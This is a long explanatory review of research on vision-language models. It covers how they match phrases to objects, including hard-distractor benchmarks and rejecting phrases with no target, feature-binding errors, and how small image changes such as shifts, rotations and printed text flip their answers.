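Ref-Adv has 5,000 targets in 2,833 photographs. Each target has at least two distractors, including at least one hard distractor, which fits part of the phrase but not all of it. Suppose a shelf holds two blue mugs, one with a chipped rim, and three white ones. If the phrase is "the blue mug with the chipped rim", the undamaged blue mug is a hard distractor. A model that uses only the colour has to guess between two mugs, and one that uses only the category has to guess among five.

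For most phrases, GPT-4o first picked the two most similar objects in a photograph, such as two blue mugs. It listed what set the pair apart from the other objects (their blue color) and what set the two apart from each other (a chip in one rim). A second step combined these details into a phrase with as little redundancy as possible. When Dong and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4o to write the whole phrase in one step, it had added too many details. Some phrases instead use a negation to rule out the similar object, as in "the blue mug whose rim is not intact". About 21% of the phrases contain a negation, compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

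People wrote the remaining phrases. Three annotators then checked every phrase, and Dong and colleagues kept it only if all three found it correct and unambiguous and confirmed the hard distractor. Only 18.7% of the machine-written phrases passed. An annotator who first chose the wrong object could reconsider after seeing the correct box, so the check establishes that people accept the answers but doesn't measure how often they would find them unaided.

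The table shows the percentage of correct boxes for two models on the original phrases and on three altered versions. The first alteration puts the words in random order, the second removes one descriptive detail, and the third replaces the phrase with "the one".

| Model and phrase | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, original | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
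| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, random word order | 82.8 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one detail removed | 88.0 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, "the one" | 35.1 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 21.4 |
| InternVL-3-14B, original | 92.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 52.3 |
| InternVL-3-14B, random word order | 84.7 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 38.6 |
| InternVL-3-14B, one detail removed | 87.1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 45.2 |
| InternVL-3-14B, "the one" | 35.9 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 22.8 |

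Qwen's accuracy was 34.4 points lower on Ref-Adv than on RefCOCO, and InternVL's was 39.7 points lower. The "the one" rows show the results without a description. Both models still find more than a third of the RefCOCO targets, perhaps because the targets stand out or because the models saw similar data in training. On Ref-Adv, their accuracy without a description is about that of a random choice among five objects.

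When the words in each phrase were scrambled, Qwen kept 89% of its original accuracy on RefCOCO and 71% on Ref-Adv. Word order therefore matters more on Ref-Adv, although some of the difference must come from phrase length, because scrambling three or four words destroys less information than scrambling eleven.

The results for removing a detail are less convincing. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts, but Qwen's accuracy fell by only 6.4 points there, compared with 4.7 on RefCOCO. If every detail were necessary, removing one would leave a phrase that fits at least two objects, and even a model that understood the remaining words perfectly would be right only about half the time. Qwen was still right 51.9% of the time, although it often fails on the intact phrases. Many of the phrases must therefore still contain a detail the model doesn't need.

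### Scores of other models on Ref-Adv

GPT-4o scored highest on the full benchmark, with 63.7%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.1%. But GPT-4o chose from numbered objects that another program had outlined, whereas Gemini had to draw its own boxes. GPT-4o had also helped write the phrases, which may have favoured it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also chose from numbered objects, scored 45.2%.

Newer open models do better, but their scores level off as the models get larger. On a public subset of 1,142 phrases, Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.3% and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 68.0%. The larger model scored 70.1% with two or three distractors and 56.6% with seven or more. Its overall score fell to 34.2% when the overlap required for a correct box rose from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.9, so about half of the boxes counted as correct at 0.5 were fairly loose.

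Reasoning steps help here, although they hardly helped with shadows. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.2% in its ordinary version and 59.5% in the version trained to reason before answering. Prompting a model to reason is less reliable than training it to. Prompting raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on the full benchmark from 54.1% to 58.3%, but lowered it on the public subset from 54.0% to 52.4%.

### Crowded scenes, small targets and chains of relations

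*RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the matching of phrases to objects into six tasks to find out what makes a phrase hard. The team wrote 1,000 phrases for each task with the help of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and ten annotators corrected them. Five tasks each identify the target in a different way: by its attributes, its position relative to other kinds of object, its place in a row of similar objects, a comparison with another object, or its use. In the sixth, nothing in the image fits the phrase.

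For the five tasks with a target, Gao and colleagues average each model's accuracy over nine IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the usual ones. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest, with 71.4%. They also ran several models on the RefCOCO sets, which allows two more comparisons with Ref-Adv. CogVLM-Grounding averaged 89.0% on those sets and scored 51.5% on Ref-Adv. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were 86.7% and 49.3%. These figures come from different research groups, but the drops are similar to those in the table.

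Gao and colleagues sorted the phrases in the attribute and position tasks by difficulty in three ways. Average performance fell by 20.77% as the number of distractors increased, by 25.64% as the target became smaller, and by 10.88% as the phrase mentioned more intermediate objects. For example, "the cup on the tray next to the lamp" has two intermediate objects, the tray and the lamp.

The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines. If a model scores 65% on large targets, a decline of 25.64 points takes it to about 39%, while a relative decline of 25.64% takes it to about 48%. Points are more likely, because Gao and colleagues also report a drop of 6.02% from the perception tasks to two of the reasoning tasks, and the average gap between these tasks in their results table is about 5.8 points, or about 13% in relative terms.

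The three declines can't be attributed to three separate causes, because crowded photographs also tend to have smaller objects. Object size also affects the scoring. If a model's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.90 for an object 200 pixels wide and 0.67 for one 50 pixels wide. The first box passes all nine thresholds and the second passes only four. Some of the 25.64% may therefore reflect less accurate boxes around the right object.

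An even larger problem of this kind probably explains the low scores of proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.6% on RefBench-PRO but found 59.1% of targets on Ref-Adv, where Dong and colleagues had adapted the prompt to each model's coordinate system.

### Phrases that match nothing

If someone asks a model to find a green cup in an image that has only a red one, the model should draw no box. RefCOCO doesn't test this, because every phrase in it has a target. For RefBench-PRO's rejection task, Gao and colleagues changed one detail of a real object's description, such as its colour, so that the phrase no longer fit anything in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly drew no box for only 3.1% of these phrases.

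*Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces OpenRef, a benchmark of 32,735 phrases that may have no target, one target or several. Its images include drone views, dark scenes and bad weather as well as ordinary views. On phrases that have targets, Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest F1 score, 63.7%, compared with 94.1% on RefCOCO. It scored 74.7% on one subset with single targets, but 35.5% on phrases with several targets and 27.7% on phrases with ordinal words such as "third". Its lead may be partly due to how the benchmark was built, because Qwen3-VL drew the first version of many of the bounding boxes before people corrected them.

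For phrases without a target, Wu and Zhang give partial credit when a model draws a box with low confidence. If a model draws boxes with confidences c₁, c₂ and so on, its score for the phrase is

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

A model scores 1 if it draws no box, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it draws two boxes with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. The rejection score is the average over all such phrases. The table compares it with the simpler rejection score in RefBench-PRO, which counts any box as an error.

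| Model | OpenRef: finding targets | OpenRef: rejection | RefBench-PRO: finding targets | RefBench-PRO: rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 71.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 14.1 | 57.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.1 | 90.9 | 45.4 | 28.5 |
| MiMo-VL-RL-7B | 37.6 | 20.7 | 56.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 58.9 | 78.7 | – | – |
| Mistral-3-8B | 5.9 | 70.9 | – | – |

A high rejection score means little by itself. Mistral-3 scores 70.9% on rejection but only 5.9% on finding targets, so it may fail to produce usable boxes for any phrase. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the opposite problem and nearly always draws a box.

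Partial credit can't explain much of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's two rejection scores, 84.6% and 15.8%, since it added 2 to 12 points for the five models that Wu and Zhang scored both ways. The phrases and prompts probably matter more. On OpenRef, the model rejected every false phrase about a landmark but scored only 58.0% on those with ordinals, which require counting. Gao and colleagues found that the prompt mattered too, since Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64.2% of the time when they asked whether the object was present instead of asking for a box.

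Wu and Zhang's remedy is to ask a model to count the matching objects and box them, then look again if the count differs from the number of boxes. This raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rejection score from 38.1% to 91.9% and its F1 from 54.2% to 56.5%. GLM-4.6V became better at finding targets, with its F1 rising from 58.9% to 66.9%, but its rejection score fell from 78.7% to 73.0%.

### Agreement between models

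A model asked the same question again often picks the same wrong object. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of different models instead. Three models each draw one box, and boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 form a group. FORUM selects the group that the most models support, then returns the box in it that overlaps most with the others. It doesn't average the boxes, because one very loose box would distort the average.

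In one example, the phrase describes a car that is not silver. Nemotron, one of the three models, boxed a silver car, but the other two boxed the correct one, so the majority vote was correct.

On the public subset of Ref-Adv, FORUM averaged 55.4% over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, compared with 52.6% for the best published single model, Qwen3.5-397B. The difference was smaller at the usual threshold of 0.5 (69.8% against 68.0%). FORUM's advantage over its own best member almost disappeared in images with seven or more distractors (an average of 54.5% against 54.3%).

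FORUM can't correct an error that all three of its models share. It got 30% of the phrases wrong, and in 72% of those cases none of the models had found the target. Even a perfect rule for choosing among their three boxes would have located only 78.2% of the phrases correctly.

Checking whether models agree may be more useful as a warning of errors. In another set of three models, an answer was right 31% of the time when only one model supported it, 60% with two and 85% with three. A robot could ask for clarification when the models disagree, but it would still be wrong about one time in seven when all three agree. Running three models also takes more memory and computation than most robots have available.

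### Illusory conjunctions

Hard distractors also cause errors in people who have too little time to look. A person who glances at a green square and a red circle may report a red square. Treisman and Schmidt described this error, called an illusory conjunction, in 1982. With enough time, people avoid it by attending to one object at a time.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether an image contained a certain object. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right, even with 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, since it made no difference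 when colour was enough to identify the target.

Campbell and colleagues then had the models describe images of up to 15 coloured shapes and examined how the errors varied with the number of feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. In their example, a green X and a green triangle share a colour, and the green triangle and a yellow triangle share a shape. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X.

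To count the triplets in a scene, suppose a table holds a red cup, a red bowl, a blue bowl and a green cup. There are four ways to choose three of these objects:

- The red cup, red bowl and blue bowl form a triplet, because two are red and two are bowls. The possible false report is a blue cup.
- The red cup, red bowl and green cup form a triplet, because two are red and two are cups. The possible false report is a green bowl.
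- The red cup, blue bowl and green cup don't form one, because they share only the shape of the two cups.
- The red bowl, blue bowl and green cup don't form one either, because they share only the shape of the two bowls.

The scene has two triplets. If the green cup were a green plate, the scene would have one, and if no two of the four objects shared a colour or shape, it would have none. When no two objects are identical, a quicker way to count triplets is to multiply, for each object, the number of others that share its colour by the number that share its shape, and then add the results. The red cup and the red bowl contribute 1 × 1 each, and the other two objects contribute nothing.

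The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets. Campbell and colleagues interpret this as evidence of illusory conjunctions, but their measure counts every difference between the model's description and the true list of objects. Scenes with many triplets also contain many similar objects, so a model could skip some or list them twice. That would increase the error count even if the model never attached a colour to the wrong shape.

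They attribute the errors to the network using the same internal code for "red" whether the object is a cup or a bowl. Sharing codes helps it recognise combinations it has never seen, such as a purple cup, but the codes of different objects can interfere with each other. A network with a separate code for every combination would avoid the interference but would have to learn each combination separately.

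### How a network keeps track of objects

These four models are proprietary, so Campbell and colleagues couldn't examine their internal workings. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it coloured shapes on a grid and a caption that described all but one of them. To complete the caption, the model first had to identify the missing shape.

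The network did this in two stages. Its middle layers represented the missing object's position, and later layers represented its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the position code a position ID. It doesn't describe the object's colour or shape, but it is enough for the network to retrieve them.

To test whether the model uses these labels, they swapped the labels of two objects without changing the image. Each image patch has a key, a list of numbers that determines how strongly the network attends to the patch. They averaged the difference between the keys at positions A and B over many images, which gave a vector D. Because the objects varied from image to image, D mostly reflects the change in position. They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those at B:

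K′_A = K_A + D  and  K′_B = K_B − D

When asked for the colour of the object at A, the model now gave the colour of the object at B. The swap worked 93% to 99% of the time in the later layers, where the network retrieves features, and much less often in earlier layers. This is strong evidence that the model uses position to keep each object's features together, at least for simple shapes on a grid.

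The position IDs were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. On a grid of 16 objects, the model was right 79% of the time when the objects were distinct and 59% when they shared many features. Assouel and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for the correct position across scenes with distinct objects, then inserted that average into the harder scenes. Accuracy there rose to 70%, recovering about half of the loss.

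This intervention effectively gives the model the missing object's location, so it should help whatever caused the original error. It is therefore only moderate evidence that weak position IDs were the cause. Half of the loss remained after the model received the correct position, which suggests that some errors happen later, when the model retrieves the features.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied where a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, directs its attention during a search. They first confirmed that it uses shared codes. The similarities between its codes for different objects correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features, and at 0.63 with that expected from a separate code for each combination. They then gave it a search in which some distractors shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts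 when the target is a green T, and others shared none. The model attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature.

This pattern fits the idea of interference, but a sensible search would also produce it. Someone looking for a green T would check the green letters and the Ts first. The error occurs only if the model then combines the green of one object with the shape of another, and a map of its attention can't show whether this happens.

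### Learning to point, and learning from near misses

If the errors come from processing many objects at once, making a model handle them one at a time should help. The open model Molmo was trained to do this by pointing, which means writing each object's coordinates before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B's attention moves from object to object along with the coordinates, although nobody had trained its attention directly. When they replaced one object's attention map with another's, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates, so the pointing reflects an internal search.

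They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to point. They report that this eliminated binding errors in counting and search tasks, and that the improvement carried over to scenes unlike those in training. The coordinates seem to matter, because Campbell and colleagues had already prompted their models to describe each shape before answering, and the models still failed when the target shared features with the distractors. But the two studies used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much coordinates add to a description in words.

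Pointing addresses only whether a model ties features to the right object. Molmo-7B can point to both objects in a depth question, but it still did badly when their height in the image was a misleading cue to depth.

Another approach, hard-negative fine-tuning, trains a model on examples that differ from a correct one in a single detail. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 phrases, a quarter of which described objects that weren't there. The model's rejection score rose from 3.1% to 58.5%. Its accuracy on phrases whose object was present also rose, from 57.6% to 62.1%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse more often.

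Gao and colleagues then added written reasoning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for accurate boxes. Accuracy at finding targets reached 69.4%, but the rejection score stayed at 58.2%, so the model still boxed something for about four in ten phrases that matched nothing. Some of the earlier gain in rejection may come from learning what the altered phrases look like, because the same procedure produced the training and test phrases.

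Campbell and colleagues warn that further training on scenes with many objects could make a model worse at recognising new combinations, if it avoids interference by learning a separate code for each combination. The results so far don't show such a decline. Gao and colleagues' model improved slightly on the RefCOCO sets, from 86.7% to 88.8%, and the models trained to point did well on unfamiliar scenes. But RefCOCO rarely requires a model to recognise unusual combinations, so it is a poor test of this prediction.

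### What went wrong when the box is wrong

A robot that grasps the wrong object may have failed to detect the right one, detected it but described it wrongly, or described everything correctly and still chosen the wrong one. Benchmarks usually count all three as the same error.

A model is most likely to fail to detect an object when the object is small. About 73% of the targets in OpenRef cover less than 1% of the image. In a drone photograph 1,000 pixels wide and high, a van of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.04%. A model that misses this van may draw a box around a larger one nearby, which looks like a misunderstanding of the phrase.

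"The yellow X" is a wrong description. The model has detected the X and the yellow triangle but attached the triangle's colour to the X. If someone then asks for the yellow X, the model will draw a box around an object that doesn't match instead of rejecting the phrase.

Nemotron's choice of the silver car is probably a case of choosing the wrong candidate. The car's colour is easy to see and the phrase excluded that colour, so the model seems to have ignored the "not". Negation doesn't always make phrases harder, though. Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest of FORUM's members, averaged 57.5% on phrases with a negation and 48.7% on those without.

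Follow-up questions could separate these errors. If a model can't box the small van when asked for every van in the image, it probably hasn't detected that van, and a sharper or enlarged image may help. If it boxes the van but gives the wrong colour when someone marks it, the problem is binding, which pointing may reduce. If it gets both right and still chooses another van, the error is in how it applies the phrase, and training on near misses or comparing several models is more likely to help. Such questions are needed to interpret Sato and colleagues' figure of 72%. In those cases no model found the target, but the boxes alone don't show whether all three models missed the object or all three detected it and chose something else.

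## Perturbation tests: why small image changes flip answers

The benchmarks described so far show a model each image once. A robot's camera rarely takes the same picture twice, so it also matters whether the model's answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) report a case where the answer changed. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, and it answered "yes", but it answered "no" when they moved the image two pixels to the left.

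A nuisance change, such as a two-pixel shift, leaves the correct answer the same. A flip occurs when the model's answer changes anyway. A flip can also correct a wrong answer, so not every flip is a new error.

### Two ways to count flips

The flip rate is the share of altered images on which a model's answer differs from its answer to the original. The share of affected images is the percentage of originals for which at least one alteration changes the answer. Suppose researchers alter each of 10 images in 20 ways, and 14 of the 200 answers change, all on three of the original images. The flip rate is 7%, and the share of affected images is 30%. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) call these measures "instance flip rate" and "image vulnerability" in *Same Answer, Different Representations*.

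The share of affected images rises with the number of alterations, so it is comparable only between studies that tried similar sets of alterations. Comparing this share with the flip rate shows how unevenly flips are spread across images. Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each image in 27 ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a flip rate of 7%. If every alteration had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 1 − 0.93²⁷ = 86% of the images would have been affected, but only 36% were. For those images, the answer changed on an average of about five of the 27 versions.

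### The gap between the top two answers

A model scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose "yes" scores 4.1 and "no" scores 3.8, a margin of 0.3. If a small change to the image lowers "yes" by 0.2 and raises "no" by 0.2, the scores become 3.9 and 4.0, and the model answers "no". The change shifts the margin by 0.4, so an original margin of 2.0 would have fallen to 1.6 and the answer would have stayed the same.

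An answer therefore flips when the shift towards a rival answer is larger than the gap. When scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, a gap of 0.3 between two answers means 57% against 43%, and a gap of 2.0 means 88% against 12%. A flip can come from a small gap or a large shift. In the butterfly example, the shift was large. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the answer's probability swung widely from one offset to the next instead of hovering around 50%.

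### What a two-pixel shift does to every patch

A person can barely see a two-pixel shift, but it changes the content of every patch the vision encoder receives, because the grid of patches stays in place when the image moves. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a two-pixel shift to the left pushes two columns of pixels out of each patch and brings in two from the patch on its right. The other 14 columns stay in the patch but move two pixels to the left.

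A pixel's place in its patch matters because the encoder multiplies each pixel's value by a weight that depends on that place, then adds up the results. For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 10, 10, 90 and 90, with weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1. The sum is 160, a strong response to the edge in the middle. After a shift of one pixel, the row contains 10, 90, 90 and 90, and the sum is 80. After a shift of two pixels, the edge falls between two patches, so the row contains only 90s and the sum is zero. Later layers combine many such sums and can usually compensate, which would explain why most shifts don't change the answer.

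Shifting an image by exactly one patch width would keep the patches intact but give each of them a different position code. Cui and colleagues changed most of the left-right answers of three VLMs by shifting the encoder's position codes by half the grid, without changing the image. That shift is far larger than a few pixels, though.

Evidence from other alterations fits this account. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images of two benchmarks. On general visual questions, light "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally, lowered the average accuracy of nine open models by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Displacing pixels therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than changing their brightness, at least when the answer is short.

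A more direct test was inconclusive. Wani and colleagues measured how much the codes of neighbouring patches differ and how much each alteration changed that difference. Shifts that flipped the answer changed it by 15.3 on average, compared with 10.3 for all shifts, but the standard deviation was about 68 in both groups. For rotations, the average change was slightly smaller when the answer flipped.

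### Flip rates for ordinary alterations

Rosenfeld and colleagues used 27 alterations: eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, eight cases of padding or cropping by the same amounts, three ways of shrinking the image to 90%, two rotations by 30 degrees, and six short texts printed in red near the centre. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other. The questions had short, fixed answers and came from four benchmarks. One of them, NaturalBench, pairs every question with two photographs that have different correct answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image.

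The table shows the results on NaturalBench. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the share of affected images, both in per cent. The two proprietary models were tested on only the first 560 images.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6 / 17 | 8 / 19 | 7 / 17 |
| Padding or cropping | 7 / 17 | 8 / 18 | 7 / 17 |
| Shrinking | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
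| Shrinking with padding | 8 / 9 | 8 / 11 | 8 / 10 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8 / 17 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 16 |
| Printed text | 9 / 25 | 34 / 92 | 12 / 41 |
| All alterations | 7 / 36 | 14 / 93 | 8 / 49 |

Apart from the printed text, the three models are similar. On three other benchmarks, which include questions about documents and signs, the alterations affected 34% to 38% of the images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B was less stable on NaturalBench, with 52% of the images affected. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most stable, with 23%. This may be partly because it first reduces every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which turns a two-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide into a shift of about two-thirds of a pixel.

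Printed text is a different kind of test because a model may read it as an instruction. Two of the six texts told the model to answer "I don't know" or "Maybe", which were not among the options. A model that obeyed only those two would have a flip rate of 33% and change its answer at least once on nearly every image, which is close to GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o's high figure may therefore be due more to how it treats written instructions than to unstable perception.

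Rotating an image may change the correct answer, for instance by changing what counts as "top left". Rosenfeld and colleagues used another model to pick out the questions that depend on orientation, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to those questions flipped more often, but a considerable number of answers also flipped on questions where orientation is irrelevant. Wani and colleagues addressed the same concern by testing alterations that can't move anything in the image. On 100 photographs, blur flipped 8.0% of a small model's answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, similar to the rates for geometric changes on another dataset.

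### Stable answers are more often correct

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. When its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration, it was right 88% of the time. When the answer also stayed the same after the question was reworded and translated, it was right 91% of the time, but only 43% of the questions met both conditions.

The model was also unreliable on the visually unstable questions. The figures above imply that it answered between 56% and 62% of them correctly, while guessing between two options would give 50%. This is a range because Rosenfeld and colleagues give the share of visually stable questions as 71% in this analysis and 64% in their main results.

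A robot could put the same question to its model several times with slightly shifted images and distrust an answer that changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that flips in the answers of small open models also help predict whether a larger model is right. They trained a simple classifier on these flips and used it to select answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The selection contained 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the selected answers were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence, at the same precision, captured only 21% of its correct answers. The improvement in precision is modest, though, since Gemini was right 82% of the time without any selection.

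A model that ignored the image would give the same answer after every edit, so stability doesn't prove correctness. *VisualFLIP* (2026) therefore makes small edits that do change the correct answer, such as altering the order in which a pencil line passes a set of shapes. A good model has to change its answer accordingly.

### More accurate models are not always steadier

Wani and colleagues applied similar alterations to images from SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Their main figures come from a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. At least one alteration changed the model's answer on 37.6% of the images. The flip rate was 6.2% for sideways shifts, 12.2% for rotations and 19.2% for printed text.

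The printed text always named an option the model had not chosen, so the answer flipped whenever the model followed the text. Two controls separate the effect of the words from the effect of covering part of the image. Random letters in the same place flipped 6.4% of answers, and an empty box flipped 4.3%. Most of the effect of printed text therefore comes from its meaning.

Average accuracy hides most flips because many of them offset each other. In one run with about 28,000 shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong, 618 wrong answers became correct, and about 400 changed from one wrong option to another. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although roughly 1,700 answers had changed.

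The next table compares models from three families on SEEDBench. It leaves out Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy was unusually low with the scoring method used.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate, printed text (%) | Images affected by any alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
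| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0 | 31.6 | 67.1 |

In each family, the smallest model is the least accurate but also the least affected by small image changes. The most stable model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, answers only a third of four-option questions correctly. But larger models aren't always less stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and found that the larger one was more stable.

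### When the answer holds but the internal state moves

Wani and colleagues also recorded the network's internal state for the original and altered images, and compared the change with the average distance between the states for two unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a sideways shift moved the state by 4% of that distance and printed text moved it by 78%. Yet printed text changed fewer than a fifth of the answers, so the state must often have changed a lot while the answer stayed the same. Wani and colleagues conclude that a model can keep giving the same answer even when its internal processing is unstable.

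The margin explanation accounts for this. Close to the output, each answer's score is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state h, so the gap between the top two scores is also a weighted sum, w · h. An alteration that moves the state by Δh changes the gap by w · Δh, which means only movement along w changes the gap. Suppose the state has two numbers, w is (1, 0) and the gap is 0.3. A movement of (0, 5) leaves the gap unchanged, while the much smaller movement (−0.4, 0) changes it to −0.1 and reverses the answer.

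Large drift is therefore not necessarily a fault. Printed text adds something new to the image, so an accurate representation of the image should change. The 78% also comes from states recorded while the model wrote a free-form answer, so some of the distance may reflect different wording. In Gemma-3-4B, printed text moved the corresponding state by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images.

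### Are flips just noise on hard questions?

A model that samples its outputs randomly can change its answer even when shown the identical image again. Rosenfeld and colleagues ruled this out for most of their tests by turning off random sampling, so that a model always picks its highest-scoring output. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, repeated one complete set of tests on open models and reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. When outputs are repeatable in this way, a flip must come from the change to the image.

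Jung and colleagues showed four models science questions with 15 versions of each image, made about 1.4 to 1.6 times brighter or darker. At least one version changed the answer on 9.6% of the images for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. They confirmed exact repeatability only for the open models, so some of the flips in the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, may be ordinary variation between runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) control for such variation in *VLM-UQBench*. They sample several answers to the same unaltered image, split them into two halves, and measure how much the model's uncertainty appears to change between the halves.

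The other half of the objection, that flips happen on hard questions, is largely right. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, visual stability correlated with the model's confidence at 0.76. Different models also tend to flip on the same images. The odds that an image flipped Claude Opus 4.8 were about five times higher if it also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B.

Flips on hard questions still do harm. In Wani and colleagues' run, shifting the image by at most 16 pixels made 4% of the correct answers wrong. A robot that asks only once can't tell when a slightly different picture would have produced a different answer. Confidence measures don't always reveal this either. Wang and colleagues found that increases in estimated uncertainty only weakly tracked which answers went from right to wrong. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the probability of a flip stayed between 0.48 and 0.60 regardless of the model's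 margin on the original image.

That last result seems to contradict the high correlation with confidence. One likely reason for the difference is output length. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked for an answer of a word or so, which depends on a single choice. The models in Jung and colleagues' tests wrote out their reasoning first, and each word was another choice that an alteration could change.

### Repairing flips with FlipDir

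Jung and colleagues followed such outputs word by word. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for two nearly identical images until it chose "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. It then reached different conclusions about the robot's next action. At 93.0% of the points where two outputs diverged, the probabilities of the two most likely next words differed by less than 0.3. This was true of only 11.7% of the other words. The margin explanation therefore also holds within longer outputs, although the margin at one point isn't enough to predict which answers will flip.

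The repair method, FlipDir, uses these small margins to decide when to intervene. It first needs pairs of images, each made up of an original and an altered version that flipped the answer. For each pair, it subtracts the network's internal state for the original from its state for the altered image. It then finds the eight directions that best summarise these differences.

When the model later answers a new question, FlipDir weakens the part of its internal state that lies along these directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the new state is

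h′ = h − α(u · h)u

where α sets the strength. If h is (2, 3), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new state is (1, 3). FlipDir starts doing this when the two likeliest next words are less than 0.3 apart in probability, and stops once the difference exceeds 0.7. It doesn't need the original image at this stage.

The approach assumes that flips depend on the direction in which the state moves. In support of this, Jung and colleagues found that the state moved nearly the same distance whether or not the answer flipped (15.2 and 15.6). Rosenfeld and colleagues had found larger movements when the answer flipped, so the role of distance is unsettled.

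FlipDir restores many flipped answers but also changes some that were stable. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and alteration that Jung and colleagues tested. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the flip rate at which FlipDir would restore as many answers as it disturbs among the altered images.

| Model and test | Answers kept on originals (%) | Stable answers kept (%) | Flipped answers restored (%) | Break-even flip rate (%) |
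|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robot scenes, brightness | 92.5 | 93.2 | 67.3 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, science, JPEG compression | 87.2 | 87.1 | 66.3 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B, robot scenes, smudged lens | 87.8 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B, science, brightness | 70.2 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 38 |

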